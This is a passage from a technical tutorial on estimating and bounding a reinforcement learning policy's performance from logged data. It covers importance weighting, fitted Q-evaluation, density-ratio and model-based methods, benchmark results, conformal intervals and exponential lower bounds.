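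If clicks are independent and each rollout can produce 0 to 20 of them, the empirical Bernstein bound would give the 0.077 floor from about 36,000 fresh rollouts of the new policy. Certifying the same floor from logged data took about 55 times as many rollouts, in a problem with two actions, 20 steps and two policies of similar performance.

### Many action dimensions, many steps

Robots choose several continuous numbers at each step, and every one of them contributes a factor to the weight. Suppose both policies draw each number from a normal distribution with the same spread, and their means differ by Δ standard deviations. If a logged action lies z standard deviations from the behaviour policy's mean, in the direction of the candidate's mean, the logarithm of its ratio is Δz − Δ²/2. The square of the ratio then has an expected value of exp(Δ²). With m numbers per step and T steps, these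 factors multiply, so the weight's second moment (the expected value of w²) is

M = exp(mTΔ²).

The effective sample size of a weighted log is the number of fresh rollouts that would be equally informative. For a large log of n rollouts, it is roughly n/M. The table uses Δ = 0.1, a difference that would be hard to notice by watching the two robots.

| Case | Numbers per step | Steps | Second moment M | Typical weight | Fresh rollouts equivalent to a million logged ones |
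|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint, short run | 1 | 20 | 1.2 | 0.9 | about 820,000 |
| One joint, long run | 1 | 1,000 | 22,000 | 0.007 | 45 |
| Two-legged walker | 6 | 1,000 | 10²⁶ | 10⁻¹³ | none |
| Humanoid | 17 | 1,000 | 10⁷⁴ | 10⁻³⁷ | none |

For the humanoid, the typical weight is e⁻⁸⁵, but the average is exactly 1 because a few extremely rare rollouts have weights around e⁸⁵. No real log will contain one of these rollouts. Truncation doesn't help because it removes their contribution to the average. Even with a cap of one million, the truncated weights average about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so a policy with a perfect return of 1 would get a floor of essentially zero, which is valid but uninformative.

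M stays below 2 only if the walker's two policies differ by no more than about 0.01 standard deviations in every torque at every step. For the humanoid, the limit is 0.006 standard deviations. Retraining a network of any size will usually change its outputs by more than that.

The ratio between two normal distributions has no upper limit, so Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein do not apply without truncation. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) instead uses Cantelli's inequality, which requires only a finite variance. For returns in [0,1], it gives a margin of at most √((1 − δ)M / (δn)). At δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.1 takes about 2,300 rollouts in the first row of the table and 42 million in the second. The engineer has to know M, or an upper limit on it, because missing rollouts affect an estimate of M from the log just as they affect the estimate of the return. M also becomes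 infinite if the candidate's actions have at least twice the variance of the logged ones, so a noisy behaviour policy is better for this purpose than a precise one.

People often estimate the effective sample size from the log as (Σw)²/Σw², but this can be badly misleading. If every logged weight is equally tiny, the formula returns the full n, although the log contains almost no information about the candidate. A simple check is to average the weights. Their expected value is 1 whenever the behaviour policy can produce everything the candidate does, so an average of 0.001 means the log is missing the important rollouts.

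Text generation has the same problem. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token counts as an action. Suppose that at each real choice, the old model picks between two tokens with equal probability, while the new one picks them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Each such choice multiplies M by 1.04. M is 2.2 for an answer with 20 real choices and 50 for one with 100, so at 100 choices, 1,000 logged answers are about as informative as 20 fresh ones. With 500 choices, M is over 300 million and the typical weight is 1/27,000.

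Tokens to which both models assign probability near 1 have ratios near 1 and add little variance to the importance weight, so the number of tokens that had plausible alternatives matters more than the length of the text. Treating the whole answer as a single action doesn't reduce the variance, because the answer's probability is still the product of its token probabilities.

### Deterministic policies and unrecorded reasons

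In many deployed controllers, the network outputs a torque and the motor applies it, with no randomness. If actions are continuous, a deterministic candidate has no probability density to put in the numerator of the importance weight, so the weight is undefined. In practice, no logged torque will exactly equal the candidate's choice, and assigning mismatched actions probability zero makes every weight zero. With a finite set of actions, the weights are defined, but only rollouts that match the candidate at every step have nonzero weight. If the behaviour policy picks uniformly among four actions, about one ten-step rollout in a million will match.

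When the behaviour policy is deterministic, the log contains no trials of the actions it would not choose. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, require every weight to be finite, which they note excludes logs from learning algorithms whose choices are fully determined by past data. Thomas and colleagues show that their floor remains valid without full support, though it may well be zero. It remains valid because the sum for E[wR] omits only rollouts that the behaviour policy could never produce, and since returns are never negative, omitting them can only lower the sum.

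The usual fix is to add noise to both policies. The certificate then covers the noisy candidate, not the deterministic one that the operator may have wanted to deploy. Less noise brings the noisy candidate closer to the deterministic one but makes the weights worse, because Δ is the gap between the logging and candidate policies in standard deviations of the noise. Reducing the noise tenfold makes Δ ten times as large and multiplies the exponent of M by 100.

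The probabilities in the denominator must also be the ones with which the logged actions were actually chosen. A computer can log them, but a doctor who adjusts insulin doses does not write down the probability of each dose. Estimating those probabilities from the records introduces an error that the bounds above do not cover. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, stresses the assumption that logged actions depend only on recorded information, which may also fail. If doctors gave larger doses to patients who looked robust, and nobody recorded how the patients looked, the weighted records would make large doses appear safer than they are, and more records of the same kind would not correct this.

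### Bounding performance from above

The engineer sometimes needs an upper bound on J(π) as well as a lower bound. For example, if J(π) is the average blood sugar under a dosing policy, it must be neither too high nor too low.

Truncating large values of wR does not give a valid upper bound on J(π), because truncation lowers the mean and an upper bound on the lowered mean may be below J(π). *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) gives the general rule that cutting off the upper tail keeps a lower bound valid, and cutting off the lower tail keeps an upper bound valid. Weighted returns have a long upper tail, so truncating that tail is safe only for lower bounds.

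The solution is to weight the shortfall 1 − R instead. The quantity w(1 − R) is never negative and has an expected value of 1 − J(π) under full support, so the truncated bound gives a floor K on 1 − J(π). Then

J(π) ≤ 1 − K.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues call this the mirroring trick and credit it to Thomas and colleagues. To certify that J(π) lies between 0.4 and 0.6, an engineer computes a floor from wR and a ceiling from w(1 − R), each with half of δ. A floor of 0.44 and a K of 0.43 would put J(π) between 0.44 and 1 − 0.43 = 0.57, so the policy would pass.

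The floor and the ceiling are rarely equally tight. On mountain car, the truncated floor was 0.154, about 81 per cent of the average weighted return of 0.191. The shortfall averaged about 0.81. If its floor were also 81 per cent of its average, the ceiling on the return would be about 0.35, four times as far from the estimate of 0.191 as the floor is.

Both bounds remain valid when the behaviour policy cannot produce some of the candidate's rollouts, but the interval between them no longer shrinks to zero as the log grows. If these make up a fifth of the candidate's rollouts, the expected values of wR and w(1 − R) add up to 0.8 instead of 1, so even an infinite log leaves an interval 0.2 wide.

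### Smoothing and betting

Strict bounds on weighted returns are often so loose that practitioners abandon them. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes strict intervals as usually too pessimistic and uses normal approximations instead. Lower bounds computed this way tend to be conservative, like the t bound on skewed data, but an upper bound computed directly from wR would tend to be too low, which is dangerous. Newer methods recover some of the tightness and keep the guarantee.

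A hard cap treats weighted returns of 101 and one million identically and leaves 99 untouched. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, compress large values gradually instead. Written for rewards, their estimator replaces a weighted return X by ln(1 + λX)/λ. With λ = 0.01, a value of 1 becomes 0.995, a value of 100 becomes 69, and a value of one billion becomes about 1,600. The floor is

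L = [exp( (1/n) Σ ln(1 + λXᵢ) − ln(1/δ)/n ) − 1] / λ.

The proof follows the pattern of Hoeffding's. The weighted returns Xᵢ are independent with mean J, so the product of the n factors 1 + λXᵢ has expected value (1 + λJ)ⁿ. The product therefore stays below (1 + λJ)ⁿ/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, and solving for J gives the formula. The formula does not depend on the largest possible weight, and the engineer only has to fix λ in advance, for example at 1/√n.

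Sakhi and colleagues compared this bound with older ones on one-step decisions. To create these, they turned a standard classification data set into a guessing task with noisy rewards. The table shows the gap between the certified and true expected rewards as a share of the true expected reward.

| Logged decisions | Self-normalised weights | Clipped weights with empirical Bernstein | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
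|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100% | 91.7% | 37.3% | 36.2% |
| 1,024 | 79.4% | 55.4% | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| 4,096 | 47.2% | 32.7% | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| 16,384 | 25.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

Implicit exploration adds a small constant to the probability in the denominator, which limits how large any importance weight can get. Logarithmic smoothing is only slightly tighter, but both are far tighter than clipping with empirical Bernstein, which needs 16,384 decisions to match the tightness they reach with fewer than 4,096. In a one-step problem, failing the older empirical Bernstein bound is therefore not a good enough reason to reject a policy.

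Sakhi and colleagues left sequential problems to future work. The proof above also holds when each Xᵢ is the weighted return of a whole rollout, but the result will be poor if the weights vary as much as the walker's, because nearly every Xᵢ and its logarithmic replacement will then be close to zero.

The betting method for fresh rollouts also works on logged data. Waudby-Smith and colleagues multiply the imaginary money by 1 + λ(wR − J₀) after each logged decision, where J₀ is the value they want to rule out. Since wR is never negative, the money cannot go below zero as long as λ is less than 1/J₀, however large the weights are. In their example, a trial gives a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in 1,000 in a small high-risk group. Most weights for the new treatment are therefore 5, and the largest is 1,000. That largest weight loosens any bound that depends on the maximum,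 even though it applies only to the small group, whereas the betting bound depends on how much the weighted rewards vary. The betting bound also remains valid if the behaviour policy keeps learning during the trial.

### Shorter products and coarser weights

Smoothing tames the tail but leaves the product of T ratios in place. Several other methods shorten the product.

Per-decision weights multiply each reward by the product of the ratios up to its own step only. The estimate remains unbiased because a reward at step 10 cannot depend on actions at step 11. For the walker, with Δ = 0.1, M grows with the step number t as exp(0.06t). A million logged rollouts are equivalent to 10,000 fresh ones for the reward at step 77, but to only one at step 230. A floor built this way could include the rewards from roughly the first fifth of the walker's run and would have to count the rest as zero. If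 the only reward comes at the end, as with a finished task or a graded answer, per-decision weights are identical to ordinary ones.

*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens and Thomas, 2022) drops ratios from the product at states where the choice of action hardly matters. The variance then grows exponentially with the number of visits to the remaining states instead of the length of the run. A robot that crosses an empty hall between two narrow doors might need weights only at the doors. But if the dropped ratios correlate with the return, dropping them biases the result by an amount the engineer can only estimate, and a floor that ignores this bias is not guaranteed to hold.

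Self-normalised weighting divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The estimate always lies between 0 and 1 and usually varies much less. It is also biased towards the behaviour policy. With a single rollout, the weight cancels and the estimate is the logged return. Bossens and Thomas note that the variance still grows exponentially with the length of the run. Bounds for self-normalised weights exist, but the one in the table above was the loosest of the four. Missing support is a worse problem than with ordinary weights. If a candidate chooses equally between actions with returns 0 and 1, and the log contains only the action with return 1, the self-normalised estimate is 1, twice the true value.

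Marginalised weights remove the exponential growth under suitable conditions. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, compare how likely the candidate and the logging policy are to be in a given state at step t, regardless of how they got there. They estimate these state probabilities one step at a time, which pools data from rollouts that reach the same state by different routes. Their bound on the mean squared error grows with the cube of the number of steps, or linearly once returns are rescaled to [0,1]. If no ratio of state or action probabilities exceeds 2 and rewards have no noise of their own, the bound guarantees a typical error of 0.1 for 1,000 steps with 1.6 million rollouts, far fewer than the earlier figure of 10²⁶.

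The method needs states that recur often enough to be counted, but the walker's 17 continuous readings never repeat exactly. Applying it to the walker would require training a second network to estimate the state ratios, and the bound does not cover that network's errors. When a policy generates text, the state is everything written so far, so different sequences of choices never lead to the same state. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that when the state is the entire history, no estimator can avoid exponential growth in general.

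When there are very many possible actions, as in a shop that recommends one of a million products, the engineer can group similar actions and weight the groups. Action embeddings, which describe each action by a few features, use this idea. Suppose the logging policy and the candidate recommend novels equally often, but the logging policy chooses evenly among the shop's 1,000 novels and the candidate always chooses the best one. The ordinary weight for that novel is 1,000, while the weight for the group "novels" is 1, which removes the variance problem. But the estimate is now the average success of all novels, which is too low for this candidate. For a candidate that always chose the worst novel, the estimate would be too high, and a floor based on it could be false.

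Group weights are unbiased only if the features capture everything about an action that affects the reward. Taufiq points out that this does not hold in general, and *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) adds that detailed features raise the variance again. In *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, Chandak, Liu and Lee (2025) learn the features from the log to minimize the mean squared error, and their estimates were more accurate than those of earlier methods on one synthetic and one real data set. A small mean squared error is useful for comparing products, but it does not limit how often a floor is wrong. Smoothing the ordinary weights instead is often insufficient on its own when there are very many actions, according to *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026).

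A prediction of the reward can reduce the variance without this loss of validity. The doubly robust estimator starts from the reward that a model predicts for the candidate and uses the weights only to correct the prediction's errors on logged actions. If the prediction is good, the corrections are small and large weights add less variance. Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove that their bounds hold for one-step decisions however bad the predictor is, provided that it learned only from earlier data and the action probabilities are correct. Their method limits how much the predictor can contribute to the estimate for any one decision. A looser limit gives tighter bounds in large samples but wider ones in small samples. On a long run with many joints, the weights in the correction are still as extreme as before, so a log of realistic size cannot correct the prediction and the estimate is only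 as accurate as the model.

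## Certifying from logged data with learned value functions and models

Importance weighting is nearly useless when runs are long or the robot has many joints, so the engineer has to use a network trained on the log instead. The network can predict future reward, estimate how often the candidate policy would reach each situation, or simulate the environment. All three approaches need only the log and the actions the candidate would take, so they work for deterministic policies and for logs that don't record the behaviour policy's probabilities.

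The size of the candidate's own network still doesn't matter, because the engineer only runs it to get actions. But the estimate now depends on a second network, and the engineer can use the log to find that network's errors only in situations the log contains.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) trains a network Q(s, a) to predict how much reward the candidate will collect from situation s onwards if it starts with action a. The log supplies single steps, each with a situation s, an action a, a reward r and the next situation s′. Pavse and Hanna (2023), in *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe the method as repeated regression followed by an average:

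1. For every logged step, get the candidate's action a′ in the next situation s′.
2. Compute the target r + γQ(s′, a′), using a frozen copy of the current network. The discount γ, for example 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.
3. Train the network to predict this target from s and a.
4. Update the frozen copy and repeat until the predictions settle.
5. Average Q(s₀, a₀) over the starting situations, with a₀ chosen by the candidate.

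Each regression uses only one step of data, so no product of ratios appears. The method instead assumes that the network can represent the targets in every round and that the log covers the actions the candidate takes in the situations it reaches. Errors accumulate even when both assumptions hold. If every fit is too high by ε, the final prediction is too high by ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99.

When the second assumption fails, the errors can grow without limit, even in a model with a single weight. Suppose all rewards are zero, so every true value is zero. The model predicts a value of w for the logged action in situation A, which leads to situation B. In B, it predicts 2w for the candidate's action and 0 for the only logged action. Setting w = 0 would make every prediction correct, but FQE sets the value in A to 0.99 × 2w, so each round multiplies w by 1.98. An initial error of 0.001 grows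 to more than 850 after 20 rounds, and the logged data can't correct it because they don't include the candidate's action in B.

An engineer can put an interval around an FQE estimate by bootstrapping, which means resampling the log many times, retraining the network on each resample and taking the spread of the estimates. The spread shows how much the estimate depends on which rollouts were recorded. It doesn't include errors that all the retrained networks share, such as overestimating the value of an action that never appears in the log, so the interval can be narrow and still be far from J(π).

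### Density ratios

The marginalised weights of Xie and colleagues compare how often two policies reach a state, but their method has to count visits to each state. The DICE methods (for "distribution correction estimation") train a network to estimate the ratio instead. Let ζ(s, a) be the candidate's long-run frequency of the pair (s, a) divided by its frequency in the log. Then

J(π) = E[ζ(s, a) · r] / (1 − γ),

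where the expectation is over logged steps and J(π) is the discounted return.

To find ζ without running the candidate, DICE uses a conservation rule: the candidate can only be in a situation because it started there or arrived from another situation that it visits. Written with a test function f, the rule is

E[ζ(s, a) · (f(s, a) − γf(s′, a′))] = (1 − γ) · E[f(s₀, a₀)],

and the true ratio satisfies it for every f. In practice one network represents ζ and another represents f. Training adjusts f to find the largest violation of the rule and adjusts ζ to remove it.

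The method assumes that the true ratio is finite, that the first network can represent it, and that the second can detect every wrong answer. If the second network were so limited that f could only be a constant, the rule would require only that ζ average 1, and setting ζ = 1 everywhere would satisfy it. The estimate would then be the behaviour policy's average reward, whatever the candidate does. Because all the weights are equal, its sampling error would be small, so a conventional interval would be narrow and centred on the behaviour policy's performance rather than the candidate's.

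### Learned models of the environment

The third method trains a network to predict the next situation and reward from the current situation and action, then runs the candidate inside this learned simulator. This assumes the simulator is accurate wherever the candidate goes. Suppose that at every step the predicted distribution of the next situation is within ε of the real one in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. For returns in [0,1], the simulated average return of T-step runs can then be wrong by up to Tε. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 over 1,000 steps, ε must therefore be at most 0.0001 at every step.

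Simulated rollouts take almost no compute, so it is easy to get a misleadingly narrow interval. A million of them give a Hoeffding margin of about 0.001, but the resulting lower bound holds for performance in the simulator. If the simulator's estimate of performance is off by 0.2, more simulated rollouts only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### What the benchmarks found

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, the first common test of these methods on hard control problems. The first of its two parts covers nine simulated tasks, from swinging up a pole with one motor to making a humanoid run using 21-dimensional actions. The logs come from policies in training and cover the environment well, and the target policies were trained on the same logs. The second part is closer to practice. Its logs come from random policies, human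 demonstrators and partly trained policies, and its target policies were trained separately. Its tasks include Walker2D, mazes and a robot hand with 24- to 30-dimensional actions.

Each task has between 10 and 96 target policies. Fu and colleagues found their true values by running each one for at least 1,000 fresh episodes. They then scored the estimates in three ways:

- absolute error, the distance between the estimate and the true value;
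- rank correlation, the agreement between the estimated and true order of the policies;
- regret, the performance lost by choosing the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one.

On the first part, FQE and learned models clearly beat importance sampling and DICE on all three scores. On the second, FQE had the lowest absolute error and regret, but importance sampling ranked the policies better. Rank correlation was 0.69 on the first part and 0.25 on the second. No method came close to perfect on any score.

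On the tasks where the learned model did badly, it gave all policies similar values. FQE's failures were severe overestimates of poor policies, the most dangerous error for a lower bound. For the "ant" robot in a maze, no method had a low absolute error. Self-normalised, per-step importance sampling with estimated action probabilities was among the best methods at ranking policies for the running humanoid, even though weights over long runs carry almost no information about the return. Such estimates can be far from the true values and still rank policies in roughly the right order.

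*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) reports that an earlier comparison of 33 methods also favoured FQE. But Fu and colleagues point out that the comparison used only discrete actions and assumed that the log covered everything the target policy might do. FQE's good reputation comes largely from tests under conditions like these.

FQE can do badly in other experiments. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) used it to score 20 policies on each of 32 tasks. The correlation between estimated and actual returns averaged 0.01. It was negative in 15 tasks, meaning that higher estimates tended to go with worse policies.

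Fakoor and colleagues attribute the problem to overestimation. When a network has no data on an action, its prediction may be too high or too low, and a policy trained to maximize predicted reward will favor actions whose predictions are too high. FQE itself doesn't maximize anything, but if the candidate came from the same log, a value network trained on that log may well overestimate the same actions. Adding a penalty whenever the predicted value of the policy's action exceeds that of the logged action raised the average correlation to 0.37, though 4 tasks still had a negative correlation. The penalty makes FQE more useful for choosing among policies, but the average correlation is still weak, and the estimate still isn't a valid lower bound.

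Pavse and Hanna measured absolute accuracy with logs of one million steps. FQE diverged on all six of their logs for Walker2D and the one-legged robot Hopper. It converged on three logs for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, with errors between 37 and 81 per cent of the performance gap between the target policy and a random one.

In two of the logs where FQE diverged, half the steps (500,000) came from the target policy. Rollouts in these environments last at most 1,000 steps, so each of these logs contained at least 500 complete rollouts of that policy. Averaging their returns would have given a valid Hoeffding lower bound no more than 0.055 below the average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Engineers should therefore check whether a log contains rollouts of the target policy before training anything on it.

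A larger value network did not solve the problem. Pavse and Hanna doubled its capacity, and in their comparison no run of either version brought the error below ten times the gap to a random policy. Limiting the targets to the range of possible returns prevented divergence, but training remained very unstable. Their own remedy is to train an encoder that gives similar descriptions to situation–action pairs with similar rewards and similar futures under the target policy, and then to run FQE on those descriptions. The error fell to 21 per cent of the gap on the medium-quality Hopper log and 46 per cent on the Walker2D one. They chose the encoder's settings by comparing estimates with the true values, however, which someone who can't run the candidate is unable to do. (They also found that it beat ordinary FQE across a wide range of settings.)

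### STITCH-OPE: better estimates, but no bound

*STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) is designed to limit the accumulation of errors in learned models. Errors accumulate when a model predicts one step at a time, because each prediction feeds into the next, while a model that generates the whole run at once must learn very long sequences. STITCH-OPE trains a diffusion model to generate short pieces of a run, each starting from the last situation of the previous piece. Pieces of eight steps worked best. During generation, the method pushes the actions towards those that are likely under the candidate policy and away from those that are likely under the behaviour policy. A separate network predicts the rewards, and the estimate is the average over the generated runs.

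Goli and colleagues tested the method on Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, using 768-step rollouts and ten target policies of varying ability for each robot. The table gives the log of the root mean squared error and then the rank correlation. A log error of 0 means the error is as large as the performance gap between the best and worst target policies, and lower errors are better.

| Robot | FQE | Importance sampling | One-step model | STITCH-OPE |
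|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −0.42; 0.17 | −0.48; −0.06 | −1.70; 0.52 | −2.33; 0.76 |
| Walker2D | −0.48; 0.41 | −0.71; 0.51 | −0.88; 0.65 | −1.33; 0.63 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.05; −0.03 | −0.84; 0.57 | −0.37; 0.32 | −0.85; 0.87 |

FQE's error on HalfCheetah is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst policies. STITCH-OPE is much better, though a density-ratio method (−1.19) and a diffusion model that generates whole runs (−1.47), neither of which is in the table, had lower errors on HalfCheetah.

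Every method was still less accurate on long runs. In a separate Hopper experiment, lengthening the run from 128 to 1,000 steps raised STITCH-OPE's logarithmic error from −4.34 to −1.61 and FQE's from −2.23 to −0.69. STITCH-OPE can also evaluate diffusion policies. Ordinary importance weights can't be used for these policies because their networks generate actions without giving the actions' probabilities. STITCH-OPE had the best result in six of nine comparisons that used diffusion policies.

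Goli and colleagues prove a bound on the mean squared error that grows exponentially with the length of a piece instead of the length of the run. The bound can't be used as a certificate because it depends on how far the learned model of the behaviour policy's eight-step pieces is from the truth, and that distance can't be determined from the log. The model would also have to be extremely accurate. If the ratio of action probabilities can reach 2.9 per step, as on the simplified mountain car, eight steps give a factor of about 5,000. To guarantee a bias below 0.1 on a return scaled to at most 1, the model would have to be within about 0.00001 of the truth in total variation. The method's estimates may well be more accurate in practice than the bound implies, but a certificate can't rely on that possibility.

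Most of this research shares this limitation. *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023), for example, uses DOPE's metrics of error, rank correlation and regret. A method that overestimated every policy by 0.3 would have perfect rank correlation and zero regret, but it would estimate a true return of 0.4 as 0.7 and pass that policy against a requirement of 0.6. Even a small average error over ten policies doesn't bound the error on an eleventh. The target policies in these benchmarks also often range from nearly random to expert, whereas a safety test usually has to judge a candidate only slightly better than the current policy.

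Prudencio and colleagues concluded in 2022 that off-policy evaluation was still too unreliable for confident predictions, and noted that most papers on learning from logs checked their final policies by running them. Off-policy estimates are still useful for choosing a candidate policy on the training part of the data, where mistakes don't invalidate the safety test.

### Methods that produce intervals

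*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation with Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) searches for every value function that is compatible with the log. For the true value function Q, the difference between r + γQ(s′, a′) and Q(s, a) averages zero for every situation and action. The method multiplies these differences for pairs of logged steps, giving more weight to pairs with similar situations and actions, and averages the products. A concentration inequality gives a threshold that this average exceeds with probability at most δ for the true Q. The certified floor is the lowest starting value among all functions whose average stays below the threshold.

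The interval widens where the log contains little relevant data, because many functions then fit the data. In the one-weight example, the interval would stay near the correct value of zero while FQE diverged, because only values of w close to zero fit the logged steps.

The method assumes that the true Q belongs to a chosen family of smooth functions and has a norm, a measure of how sharply it varies, below a limit set by the engineer. If the limit is too low, the search excludes the true Q and the interval can be narrow and wrong. If it is very high, the interval is too wide to be useful. A safe limit is hard to choose for a walker because its future reward drops abruptly once it can no longer avoid a fall. The experiments covered small control problems such as balancing an inverted pendulum.

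*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) builds an interval from density ratios. It solves the DICE problem for every slight reweighting of the logged steps within a distance that statistical theory derives from δ. The lowest and highest results are the ends of the interval. Coverage approaches the target as the log grows, if the chosen function families contain the true value function and the true ratio. Dai and colleagues tested the method on a bandit problem, two small grid games and Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. None of these is close to a 17-input walker on a 1,000-step run. The interval cannot reflect the consequences of unrecorded actions, because the method only reweights recorded steps.

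In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) resample the logged rollouts, train a new environment model on each resample and run the candidate policy in every model. They use a low percentile of the average simulated returns as the lower bound. This method needs far less data than importance sampling, but they present the bounds as approximate. Resampling can't reveal the error if every model has the same wrong form. They tested the method on mountain car and on a small navigation task called CliffWorld.

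Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, combine simulated rollouts with importance weights, so that real data can correct the simulator. Their method for average performance, DR-PPI, has four steps:

1. Train an environment model on half of the log and simulate the candidate in it.
2. For each rollout in the other half, take the importance-weighted return and subtract the average return of simulated rollouts from the same starting situation.
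3. Add the average of these differences to the simulated average.
4. Repeat with the halves exchanged, average the two results and compute an interval from the normal approximation.

A bad simulator doesn't bias the result, because the correction in step 3 cancels its error on average. The method assumes that the behaviour policy covers the candidate's actions and that the weights are bounded. Its coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data.

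The four test problems were a stock-control simulator, a sepsis-treatment simulator, HalfCheetah, and hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. For the hospital records, the logged data came from patients who received lower doses of potassium, and the target was the outcome under higher doses.

| Problem | True value | Width: importance sampling | Width: simulated rollouts simply added | Width: DR-PPI | Coverage: DR-PPI |
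|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock control | −428.5 | 1,930 | 55 (missed) | 1,918 | 96% |
| Sepsis | −0.56 | 1.58 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 | 96% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,976 | 282 | 152 (missed) | 282 | 96% |
| Potassium records | 0.746 | 1.19 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 | 98% |

*Widths of 95 per cent intervals from one data set; "missed" means that the interval excluded the true value. Coverage is over 50 repetitions, or 25 for HalfCheetah.*

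The fourth column shows how a narrow interval can miss the true value. Mixing simulated rollouts with the real ones made the sepsis interval nearly 200 times narrower, but the interval no longer contained the true value. On HalfCheetah, the simulator alone estimated a return of 1,424, more than a quarter below the true value. Bootstrapped value networks, which Mandyam and colleagues tested for a single starting situation, gave narrow intervals that missed the true value on three of the four problems. An inaccurate value network can also make an interval far too wide. A doubly robust estimator that used one on HalfCheetah produced an interval about 5 × 10³¹ wide.

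DR-PPI's own intervals had good coverage, but only the one for HalfCheetah is narrow relative to the value it surrounds. On HalfCheetah and the hospital records, the simulator brought no visible gain over importance sampling. Mandyam and colleagues attribute this to the deterministic environment in HalfCheetah and to a poor simulator for the hospital records. The formula may also explain it, because the prediction subtracted in step 2 depends only on the starting situation. Subtracting it removes variation between starting situations but not the variance of the importance weights.

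The HalfCheetah result also calls for some caution. Its 96 per cent coverage means that 24 of 25 intervals contained the true value, so the true coverage could be as low as 82 per cent. Mandyam and colleagues also sometimes had to cap the largest weights at the square root of the number of samples, and their theory does not account for the resulting bias.

DR-PPI's coverage also depends on how accurately the behaviour policy's probabilities are known. In the stock-control problem, that policy chose evenly among 11 actions. When Mandyam and colleagues gave DR-PPI probabilities that were 0.02 too high for five actions and 0.02 too low for five others, its coverage fell to 82 per cent.

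### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction puts an interval around any predictor's output. It measures the predictor's errors on held-out cases and makes the interval wide enough to contain a chosen share of them. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the interval has the chosen coverage however bad the predictor is. Logged data break that condition because the held-out returns come from the behaviour policy, not the policy being evaluated, so the errors must be weighted to correct for the difference.

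In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) add the rewards from a few logged steps to a prediction of the rewards that follow, instead of weighting complete rollouts. They resample the held-out steps to resemble those of the candidate policy. Using fewer logged steps keeps the weights manageable but makes the interval depend more on the prediction. Their coverage guarantee is asymptotic and allows for errors in both the prediction and the weights. They tested the method on synthetic problems and on mountain car, a task whose state consists of two numbers.

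Their interval is for the return of one future run, and it need not contain the expected return. Suppose a walker scores 0.9 in 98 per cent of its runs and 0 in the rest. An interval containing only 0.9 covers 98 per cent of returns but excludes the expected return, which is 0.882. Such intervals suit an operator who wants to know what may happen to the next patient or robot, but they don't suit a safety test on J(π).

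CP-Gen, the second method in *PERRY*, uses conformal prediction to estimate performance from a given starting state. It builds an interval for the difference between a real and a simulated return, then adds that interval to the simulator's average return. Its theorem covers the difference for a single pair of runs, so again it does not guarantee coverage of the average when returns are skewed.

CP-Gen's intervals for HalfCheetah averaged 65 wide, against a return of about 1,990, and 23 of 25 contained the true value. An earlier conformal method had given an interval 190 wide. CP-Gen gets its weights by pooling runs whose starting situations and differences in return are within a small distance ε. The possible loss of coverage includes a term proportional to ε^(−3d/2)/√n, where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of samples. With HalfCheetah's 17 inputs and ε = 0.5, and ignoring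 the constants, bringing this term down to 1 takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ samples. Even then the bound guarantees nothing, so the support for these narrow intervals comes from 25 repetitions of one experiment.

### Exponential lower bounds

The algorithm caused the divergence in the one-weight example, since the log contained enough information to rule out large values. In other problems the log lacks the necessary information, and no algorithm can succeed. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that this can happen even when every policy's value function is linear in d known features of the situation and action, and the log covers all the features evenly. For some problems with H steps, any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate the target policy's value to a fixed accuracy.

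In this construction, a tiny reward can produce a large value. At each step, the log contains situations that show one feature at a time. The target policy goes through situations that combine several features, and the log has no data on what happens there. Linearity still determines their value. A situation that combines four features has twice the value of a situation with one, so a difference in the final reward doubles at every step back towards the start. After 20 steps, a difference of one millionth has grown to about 1. The engineer needs on the order of 10¹² observations to tell an average reward of one millionth from zero when individual rewards vary by about 1. For 40 steps, the number is about 10²⁴.

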